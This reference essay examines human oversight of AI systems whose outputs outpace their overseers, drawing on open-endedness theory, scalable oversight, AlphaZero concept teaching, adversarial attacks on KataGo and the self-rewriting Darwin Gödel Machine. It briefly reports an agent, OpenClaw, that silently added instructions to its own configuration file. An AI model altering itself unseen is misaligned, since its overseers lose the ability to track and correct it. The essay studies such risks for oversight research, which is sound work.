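# Human oversight of AI outputs whose novelty outpaces the people judging them

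## What it means for novelty to outpace the observer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people examine what an AI system produces and can accept it, reject it or halt the system. The output may be a proof, a program, a chess move or a new version of the system itself, and researchers call any such output an *artifact*. Oversight works only while people can judge each artifact. They can lose that ability when artifacts become too difficult for them or when more arrive than anyone has time to study.

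AI already produces a large volume of software. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects found more code and fewer human review comments per line. A reviewer can read closely without commenting, so the comment rate is only indirect evidence of inattention. But Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." The three researchers expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human overseers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

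A definition of *open-endedness* lets us say more exactly what goes wrong. The term comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers wanted to reproduce on a computer the way biological evolution keeps producing new forms. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, formally defines the term in a way that suits present-day AI. It argues that an AI able to outperform people across a wide range of tasks would have to be open-ended.

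### The definition

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An observer outside the system watches them arrive and tries to predict later ones. After t artifacts, the observer has a statistical model based on all of them. The loss ℓ(t,T) measures how badly that model predicts artifact T. It is near zero when the observer predicts the artifact well and grows as the artifact becomes more surprising.

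The system shows *novelty* if, for an observer who stops learning at any moment, a still less predictable artifact always lies ahead:

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]

In words: pick any stopping point t and any later artifact T, and somewhere beyond T there is an artifact T′ with a higher expected loss. (E stands for the average over any chance in the system's output.)

The system is *learnable* if a longer history always makes a given artifact more predictable:

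∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]

Learnability requires the expected loss on a fixed target T to fall as the history grows from t to t′. A system is *open-ended* for an observer if its artifacts are novel and learnable to that observer.

Hughes and colleagues use a television set to show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. A set that shows uniform random noise is learnable at first, because the observer gradually works out that every pattern is equally likely. After that, the only remaining uncertainty is due to chance, and the noise is no longer novel. If someone instead switches the set at intervals to another, arbitrarily chosen kind of noise, each switch may surprise the observer. The earlier kinds of noise don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is novel but not learnable.

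Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. For example, a system that designs aircraft can produce designs that are new to a mouse, but the mouse will never learn the principles of flight from them, no matter how many it sees. An aerospace engineering student finds the designs new and can learn from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aircraft can understand every design but may find none of them new.

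Hughes and colleagues use the observer's loss function to represent whether an artifact is interesting, which neither formula covers. A research student who follows another laboratory's papers, for example, attends to the methods and ignores the font. But the observer must set the loss function without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise the student could ignore the papers, invent a private line of research and call the laboratory open-ended on the basis of that research.

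Real observers watch for a limited time, so the definition includes a time horizon τ. A system is *finitely* open-ended if it stays novel and learnable for all t and T below τ, and *infinitely* open-ended if it does so however large τ is. One of the paper's examples is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its new abilities keep surprising a human observer for about a month of training, then level off because the world's variety and the capacity of the agent's neural network are limited.

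AdA runs out of novelty, but an observer can also run out of memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order of rising difficulty will find them novel and learnable for a long time, but will eventually start to forget the early ones. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, however many articles they read before it. Learnability then fails, because a longer history has stopped helping the reader.

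*ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training AI agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and argues that the method satisfies the definition's formulas. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent could keep producing new and learnable strategies indefinitely without acquiring any information that improves its performance. Their alternative counts only useful information. They define the *bit-equivalent* of a level of reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. An agent can gain far more information than it can use. In a game with a finite number of actions, for example, a single noiseless trial can reveal an infinite amount of information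 about the environment (the exact value of a continuous quantity), but choosing the best action never takes more information than the logarithm of the number of actions.

Zhu and Van Roy have worked this out only for bandit problems, simple models in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. Their objection seems right about capability, but their measure leaves out the observer, who is central to oversight. An agent can satisfy the measure even if nobody understands what the agent is doing.

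### Two ways of falling behind

The conditions of Hughes and colleagues compare losses with one another and put no ceiling on any of them. A simple example, which is this reference's own illustration, shows what follows from that. Let

ℓ(t,T) = T − k·t

for every t below T, with no randomness. Later artifacts are harder to predict, and each artifact that the observer has seen takes k off the loss. Novelty holds, because for a fixed t the artifact after T always has a loss exactly 1 higher. Learnability holds for any positive k, because moving from t to t′ lowers the loss by k·(t′ − t). So the system is open-ended for an observer with k = 1 and equally for an observer with k = 0.8.

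An overseer, meaning an observer who must also accept or reject artifacts, cares most about the next one. When artifact T arrives, the observer has seen T − 1 others, and the loss is

ℓ(T − 1, T) = T − k·(T − 1) = 1 + (1 − k)·(T − 1)

The loss stays at 1 when k = 1, but when k = 0.8 it grows to 2.8 at the tenth artifact and 20.8 at the hundredth. One can read k as the share of artifacts that the observer finds time to study. An observer who studies four in every five has missed, on average, 19.8 of the previous 99 when the hundredth arrives. Adding one step for the new artifact gives the loss of 20.8.

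Now suppose k = 1 but the observer can remember at most 50 artifacts. The loss is then T − t up to t = 50 and stays at T − 50 afterward.

| Artifact now arriving | Loss, k = 1 | Loss, k = 0.8 | Loss, k = 1 with room for 50 artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 10.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 20.8 | 50 |
| 200 | 1 | 40.8 | 150 |

Up to artifact 51, the forgetful observer predicts as well as one with perfect recall. From artifact 52, novelty continues but learnability fails, because the forgetful observer predicts artifact 52 no better after seeing 51 earlier artifacts than after seeing 50.

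The observer with k = 0.8 has a *growing lag*, and the observer whose memory is full has *stalled*. The two need different help. More study always helps an observer with a growing lag, so extra readers or a slower stream of artifacts would close the gap. A stalled observer gains nothing from further reading and needs a better way to retain what it has read. Hughes and colleagues observe that human technology has stayed open-ended to people because people compress knowledge into forms that their collective memory can keep. If one general principle replaces ten separate results, a memory with room for 50 items can cover much more.

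The definition detects the stall but not the lag. Taken strictly, it is also too sensitive to minor setbacks, since one confusing paper that leaves a student temporarily worse at predicting the next would be enough to break learnability. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version, in which the chance that a longer history fails to reduce the loss only has to stay below some small number δ. This version allows an occasional setback, but the forgetful observer still fails it because its loss is certain not to fall. The weaker version still does not detect the lag, so an overseer who wants to keep up needs a further condition, such as a fixed limit on ℓ(T − 1, T) for every T.

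### Predicting, checking, understanding and judging safety

Even an overseer whose loss stayed at 1 would have mastered only prediction. If a system proposes new drugs, its overseers might try to predict which compound it will propose next. They will certainly want to check that the compound has the claimed effect, and they may want to understand why it works. Before anyone takes it, they must judge whether it is safe. People can succeed at any one of these tasks and fail at the others.

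Checking without understanding is common and often reasonable. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) gives the examples of general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and lithium, which they still use without fully knowing. A purer case in mathematics is *formal verification*, in which a computer checks that each step of a proof follows from stated rules. This can establish that a theorem holds without anyone understanding why. Heidari and Mohseni add that a mathematician who checks a proof line by line may also finish without understanding why the theorem holds.

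How well people can check a result they don't understand depends on the subject. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes searches for mathematical objects with some extreme property, where a candidate either has the property or does not. When a test is exact and easy to run, the main difficulty is generating candidates. Most scientific hypotheses have no such test, and people must still decide whether an idea is correct, new and worth pursuing.

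Observers can also predict something without understanding it. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises the possibility of AI-made models that forecast experiments with extraordinary accuracy but that no human can comprehend. Similarly, a programmer who has read a hundred programs from one system may correctly guess the layout of the next one and still have no idea why it runs. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats prediction as one ability within understanding, alongside explaining, reasoning and challenging. Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding differently, into comprehending a claim, being able to contest it, and keeping the skills to do both without a particular AI system. They think heavy reliance on AI most readily erodes the last two. A lower prediction loss would be little evidence that an observer still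 has either.

Novelty can also outpace an observer's ability to judge safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. Understanding an output does not show that it is safe, since a toxicologist may understand a poison perfectly. Judging safety also requires some view of what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable.

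The loss ℓ measures only the first of these abilities, prediction. Observers choose their own loss function and could sensibly choose one that depends only on an artifact's dangerous features. But it would still measure how well they forecast what the system will produce, and an observer can correctly forecast a dangerous artifact without rejecting it.

### What happens when people can no longer learn from a system

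Hughes and colleagues argue that people who oversee an open-ended system need to understand, at least in part, the significance of its new artifacts. This becomes harder as the artifacts grow more complex, and at some point people can no longer give informed guidance. The system may then be unsafe. By their definition, it has also stopped being open-ended for human observers, because it is no longer learnable to them. They conclude that any open-ended system worth building should help its observers keep understanding what it produces. They suggest explanations that grow with the complexity of the system, designs that favour explainability, and systems whose goal is to teach people. They also want such systems to alert users to unexpected and possibly important artifacts.

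As a design requirement this is attractive. As an argument that open-endedness and safety go together, it is weaker than it looks.

An unlearnable system is, by definition, not open-ended for people, but a definition protects nobody. When the observers stop learning, the system no longer counts as open-ended for them, but it keeps running and may still be open-ended for another observer. Hughes and colleagues note that a superhuman AI with fewer limits on its memory might judge itself open-ended after people no longer did, and they conclude that human observers must come first where safety is concerned. That conclusion is a decision about whose learning to care about and does not follow from the formulas, which admit any observer.

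The label can also still apply after people have lost the ability to give informed oversight. The argument's step from "people cannot give informed oversight" to "the system is no longer learnable" can fail, as the growing lag shows. With k = 0.8, the loss on the thousandth artifact is 200.8. By then the overseer may be approving artifacts more or less blindly, but the overseer still learns something from each one, and the system still satisfies the definition.

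Builders probably have little incentive to help people understand an AI's outputs when those outputs are easy to check. Hughes and colleagues expect otherwise. They treat understanding as a condition of usefulness as well as safety, and think superhuman intelligence will interest people only as far as people can learn to understand it. But doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. Heidari and Mohseni, who care a great deal about human understanding, begin with an imaginary oracle that gives correct answers without reasons, and they grant that most people would use its answers and should. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people can safely use a system they do not understand if they can verify what it produced.

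The same cases show that an unlearnable artifact need not be dangerous. A machine-checked proof that nobody understands does no harm while it sits in an archive. The danger comes from artifacts that people act on but cannot follow, and that they have no reliable way to check for the relevant harm.

### Whose learning counts

Whether novelty outpaces the observer depends on who the observer is. Hughes and colleagues allow the observer to be an individual, a group such as a company or government, or an AI system. Even among people, an average Go player stops being able to follow a superhuman program's play sooner than an expert does.

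A profession can keep up even when no single member can. If five specialists each study a different fifth of the artifacts, each has k = 0.2 in the loss function above and, working alone, faces a loss of 80.2 on artifact 100. If they could pool everything they learned without error, the group would have k = 1 and a loss of 1. Real groups pool knowledge imperfectly, so their loss falls somewhere between these two values.

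Most of science works this way, and Heidari and Mohseni accept it. They define understanding as held by a community, spread across members who depend on one another. But they require that people really do hold the pieces and can pass them on to new members, since group understanding means nothing if no member has to grasp anything. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing for this with *comprehension audits*, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and questions the team responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. The team answers without AI assistance. No single person has to know everything, but every key aspect needs someone who understands it. A team that fails must pause the work until it has corrected the failure. The audits are only a proposal, so there is no record yet of whether they would catch much.

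The ban on AI assistance during the audit raises the hardest version of the question. People with good AI tools can absorb more than people without them, which in the example means a higher k, but it is less clear whose k has risen. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. The result concerns people learning something new and may not carry over to experts who use AI for work they already understand.

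Heidari and Mohseni do not count an AI's understanding as part of the community's. People can ask a human expert they rely on to explain a result and can hold that expert responsible, but if only an AI understands the result, no human can contest it. They concede that part of their case would weaken if people could independently confirm the reliability and aims of AI systems. Until then, it seems right to count AI tools as part of the observer for tasks where people can test the tool separately, such as checking proofs, and to be much stricter about judgments of safety. Several methods researchers have tried go further and replace the human observer with an AI.

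### Why a safety judgment goes out of date

Overseers normally judge the artifact in front of them. In an open-ended system that judgment has a short life. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the definition of Hughes and colleagues and add a measure of harm. Write R(t,T) for the harm that an observer who has seen t artifacts expects from artifact T, and call the artifact acceptably safe if R(t,T) is no more than some limit ε. A safety certificate fails over time if there is a later artifact T′ beyond T such that

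R(t,T) ≤ ε and R(t,T′) > ε

Someone who approves a system based on artifact T has therefore learned little about the later artifact T′. With an ordinary AI model that no longer changes, a tester can at least hope that the test cases resemble later ones. There is less reason for that hope when a system keeps producing novel artifacts, because the observer's present model will predict them less well.

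A later artifact may be more novel and still entirely harmless, and Sheth and colleagues say that novelty and learnability alone cannot establish whether artifacts agree with human values. The formula also describes a milder case than the danger it is meant to capture. Both estimates come from the same observer at the same moment t, so the formula describes someone who already forecasts that T′ will exceed the limit. A worse case is an observer who wrongly expects T′ to be safe.

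Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, so their evidence comes from agents with some of the same features. In one report they cite, an agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and two weeks passed before anyone noticed the change in its behaviour. This is a single, second-hand case, but it shows how a one-time approval could become outdated without any outside event to prompt a new review. Sheth and colleagues want evaluation to continue as long as the system runs, with limits on how complex or novel successive artifacts may be. They recognise that human reviewers cannot do all of this evaluation because of the scale and difficulty of the artifacts.

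### Scalable oversight

Research on that shortage of capable human judgment is called *scalable oversight*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Proposed methods include AI critics that point out flaws, debates between AI systems before a human judge, and chains in which people use AI help to supervise a stronger AI. To test such methods on present-day models, Bowman and colleagues use *sandwiching*. They choose a task at which the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts, let the participants work with the model, and use expert-level answers only to score the result. In their trial, people who simply chatted with an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by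 about 10 percentage points on two sets of difficult questions, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The trial had only four participants per task and 100 questions each, and every question had a known answer, which truly novel artifacts lack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate and extra computing power for the overseer among the common approaches, but notes that they might not scale to superhuman systems. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a protocol in production.

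## Chess grandmasters learning concepts from AlphaZero

Scalable oversight gives a weaker judge outside help. Another way to narrow the gap is to teach the judge what the system has learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this in chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying a single human game. The researchers searched its neural network for ideas that do not appear in human play and taught some of them to four grandmasters, each a current or former world champion. (A preprint of the work came out in October 2023.)

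McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had earlier recovered many familiar human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity, which gave some reason to expect that people could understand what the network contained. Schut and colleagues looked for knowledge that the machine has and people lack. Their model case is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move, according to Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

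### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and the search explores and compares many possible continuations. Each layer of the network turns the position into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. They write it as a vector v, and the inner product of v with a position's activations z measures how strongly the concept is present.

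To find ideas that AlphaZero had acquired late in training, the researchers took two versions of the program that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. They kept the positions in which the two versions preferred different moves. For each position, the search supplies the continuation that AlphaZero rated best and several that it rated worse. The researchers then look for the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values, ‖v‖₁, such that

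v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every depth t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into a worse one. A good concept vector v therefore scores the preferred continuation higher at every move. The search for v must also exclude the zero vector, which satisfies the inequality trivially. Keeping the sum small pushes most entries of v to zero, which removes irrelevant information. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of continuations that AlphaZero's search rated about equal, because its choice between them could be arbitrary.

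To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. Layer 19 had 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, and layer 23 had 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions showed no such excess (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games), so the extra directions came from how the network represented the positions. This suggests that the network holds something that human games lack, although an extra direction is not necessarily a useful idea.

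### Filtering for what is teachable and new

The search produces many vectors that apply to only one position or restate what players already know. To remove the useless ones, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of these positions, then tested it on others it had not seen. Students trained on the concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

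The next filter tested for novelty. The researchers derived one set of basic directions from human games and another from AlphaZero's games, then measured how accurately each set could reconstruct each concept vector. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried, using the same number from each set. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every thousand candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both filters.

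A concept can pass the novelty filter without being new to people, because the filter compares concepts with games that grandmasters played, and a grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get to use it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty to humans is partly subjective, and that many of the concepts that pass the filter may resemble known ideas applied in unfamiliar settings.

The teachability filter matters more for oversight. It guaranteed that the grandmasters would see only ideas that at least one learner had picked up. Many of the rejected vectors were probably noise, but some may have represented real knowledge that the student network could not absorb. An overseer who has to approve or reject a system's next move cannot discard those vectors the way a researcher looking for good lessons can.

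### Teaching the grandmasters

For each surviving concept, the researchers made puzzles from chess positions whose best continuation satisfied the concept's inequalities. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept, and no two players received the same set. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper counts 36 to 48 puzzles per player, which appears to include the repeats in the second round. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

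| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently wasteful detour helps White a few moves later, when White can give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. White stands better after the sacrifice because the pawn move has left Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn had not moved, the sacrifice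 would lose. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

All four players improved without any explanation in words. The method produces none, and the players had no labels showing which puzzles belonged together. Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of a few concepts but warn that these may not capture them fully. They describe two puzzles that share a vector, then concede that it may not be clear what the two have in common. A player can evidently learn from examples without being able to state the lesson, as chess students always have. But someone who has learned this way would find it hard to tell a colleague what to look for, or to argue about whether the program's idea is sound.

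Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles across the 13 concepts, with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. With an average of 0.85, that much spread implies a standard error of at least 0.3. Leaving out the three level concepts, if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about one time in nine. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

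It is also uncertain whether the players learned the particular concepts. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may only have primed them to look for strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely in elite players, who routinely search for non-obvious moves. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero solutions would have helped settle the question, but the researchers made that comparison only for the student networks.

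Still, the experiment tests learnability unusually directly, by measuring whether seeing some of a system's moves helps a person predict others. It seems to help somewhat, but even after studying, four of the best players in the world missed AlphaZero's move in 27 of 51 puzzles, all drawn from concepts selected for being teachable.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from superhuman programs since 2016 without anyone extracting concepts for them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined the effect on professional play in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They analyzed the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice.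 Each move's score was 100 minus that reduction in percentage points, so a move that reduced the chance of winning by three points scored 97.

The researchers measured a game's novelty by finding the move at which its sequence of moves first differed from that of every earlier game in the collection. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new move was move 10 scored 50. For decades, the first new move came later and later, as expected when the collection keeps growing.

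Move quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty rose too, as players left known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues also compared novel moves with all other moves, adjusting for the player and the move number. Before superhuman programs appeared, novel moves were worse by about 0.61 points on average. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap but did not make novel moves better than the others.

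Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the players had merely memorised the programs' moves. Move quality improved even among the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also improved in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not help. The rise in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the collection, dated just before the programs appeared so that copied novelties would no longer count as new.

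These tests make pure memorisation implausible, but they do not rule out a good deal of copying. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that human moves have matched such programs' moves much more often since 2017, and suggest that people copy and preserve the programs' solutions. Players could well have copied some moves and understood the reasons for others.

Shin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the programs caused the improvement through greater novelty. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence on cause. Korean players who lost access to the programs during army service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The article also reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which the gain in move quality levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players gaining considerably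 more than older ones. The plateau might mean that further study no longer helped the players. It might also reflect the measure, since a move that is already nearly as good as the program's has little room to improve.

Hughes and colleagues cite the Go study as evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system. The study supports that claim, but it does not show that people caught up. A person can expect to lose every game against AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that the system reached 5,185 Elo, while no human player has passed 3,900.

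### A weakness that strong play concealed

KataGo, which the Go study used to measure quality, turned out to have a serious flaw. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat it. Such programs usually train against copies of themselves, but this one played a fixed version of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to anticipate its replies. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

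The adversary loses to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't recognize the danger until it is too late to prevent the capture. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, so more thinking time doesn't solve the problem. The trick also works on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts can learn it and beat these programs without a computer's help.

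Professionals had by then been studying with superhuman programs for years, but ordinary play had not revealed the flaw to them. It is easy to understand once someone points it out, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can readily teach novices how to defend against the attack. The experts could therefore have recognised the fault but had no reason to look for it. People who judge a system by its usual performance will tend to miss failures that do not occur in ordinary use.

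Tseng and colleagues also tested whether three defences could repair the weakness:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to the program's training. The resulting versions resisted the original adversary, but a new variant of the attack beat the version of May 2024 in 56% of games, even with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found an unrelated exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and used it to win 91% of games against a version from December 2023 on a smaller search.
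- The researchers put a defender and an attacker through nine rounds of training against each other. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A newly trained adversary then won 81% of games against it at a modest search setting, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. Ring attacks beat that program too.

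The defences helped somewhat. The defender from the nine rounds was harder to exploit when it searched more deeply, and the developer's training appears to have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But as of June 2024, none of the three withstood an adversary trained specifically against it. The successful variants of the ring attack look much alike to a person and are about equally easy for a person to stop. The programs apparently never learned the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured.

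This probably doesn't weaken the Go study much, since professionals seldom play the bizarre positions that the adversary creates. It matters more for the idea of teaching overseers, because the chess experiment counted a grandmaster's answer as correct when it agreed with AlphaZero. If AlphaZero had been wrong about a kind of position, the experiment would have marked players correct for learning its mistake.

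### Without a scoreboard

Chess and Go have fixed rules, and every game ends with a result. In *The Legibility Problem*, an essay for Asimov Press, Matthew Carter (2026) doubts that AI people can't understand will be as easy to work with in science. Chess players trust engines because they win, even when players can't explain the moves. A chess engine also can't change how the pieces move, whereas a scientific system might replace the concepts people use to describe a field. Past changes of that kind, such as germ theory or quantum mechanics, took generations to spread. Carter thinks AI could compress future ones into months or years. He mainly fears that discoveries will be stranded in a mass of AI-generated results that no human institution can interpret or use.

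Carter goes too far when he says that discoveries people cannot interpret cannot be deployed. His own example, the diabetes drug metformin, is like lithium in being widely used but not fully understood. His reply is that metformin came through a long chain of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. Doctors may not know the mechanism, but they know what the drug is and what the trials measured. They could lack even that knowledge about a discovery if a system expressed it in terms that no laboratory or regulator recognised. The stranding argument is therefore strongest for results that people cannot work out how to test. When they can test them, the number of results seems the greater obstacle, since somebody still has to decide which ones deserve a trial.

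The chess method would not help much with the hardest of these cases, because it relies on a trustworthy ranking at almost every step. The researchers find concepts using the way AlphaZero's search ranks continuations, and they treat its preferred move as the correct answer for both the student network and the grandmasters. This is reasonable because the program learned its preferences from the results of games. A system that proposes theories of ageing has no comparable record behind its preferences, so people who learn from it might pick up its biases along with its insights. Researchers can also test the novelty of a chess concept against a large archive of expert games, whereas the scientific literature is a much less complete record of what scientists know.

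Parts of the method may transfer more easily. Schut and colleagues suggest that it could serve as a framework for other systems, though they did not try any. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links their use of contrasting examples to representation engineering, which looks for meaningful directions inside neural networks and uses them to monitor or control behaviour. The post also cites an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that ways of discovering concepts without human labels should scale to superhuman systems. However, besides finding directions, the chess study showed that people who studied examples of them performed better on new problems. Running that test in science would require somebody to know the answers to the problems first.

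Carter, who does not want AI science to slow down, proposes a "translation layer" between AI and human science, with systems built to explain findings rather than make them, and new archives in which people can question the results. (A later section covers a different approach, which trains the original system to write answers that people can check.) Such explanations could save experts a great deal of time. But a translator may produce a clearer account by leaving out a doubtful step, and a reader who cannot follow the original is unlikely to notice. People would need to test the translator on findings they already understand, then hope it is as accurate on those they do not.

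Code is a more favourable case than most science because programmers can run a program and see whether it passes its tests, which gives them a partial measure of success. They could compare successful programs with failed ones, much as Schut and colleagues compared good continuations with bad, and teach reviewers the patterns that separate them. But the tests would cover only the failures that somebody had thought of. KataGo had an excellent record by the usual measure in Go, and researchers found its flaw only when they built an opponent to look for one. Reviewers of AI-written code need to search for failures in a similar way, even if they have learned to read the code well.

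## The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself

The grandmasters learned from a fixed version of AlphaZero. Overseeing a self-modifying system is harder, because the next version may differ from the one just examined. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own source code. They built it to be open-ended, and the artifacts it produces are new versions of itself.

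The "Gödel Machine" part of the name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in *Goedel Machines* that a program could rewrite itself whenever it had proved that the change would help. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice. For example, an extra tool that sounds useful for a coding agent may confuse the language model that has to use it. The researchers therefore test each new version on a benchmark and keep many variants to build on, an idea they borrow from Darwinian evolution.

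### How the agent rewrites itself

The agent consists of a language model and a Python program, called the *scaffold*, that gives the model its tools, instructions and working procedure. The agent edits only the scaffold, and the model stays the same throughout a run. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole.

Each iteration has five steps:

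1. A selection rule picks a parent from an archive, which at first holds only the initial agent.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On the main benchmark, the strongest children attempt another 140.
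5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The selection rule gives each agent a weight, and an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to it:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and about 0.047 if it solves a fifth. Once the better agent has ten such children, its weight falls to about 0.045, so the weaker one becomes slightly more likely to be chosen. The agents cannot edit this rule or the archive.

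Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Among other changes, the agent gained the ability to replace part of a file instead of all of it. It also began making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose the best.

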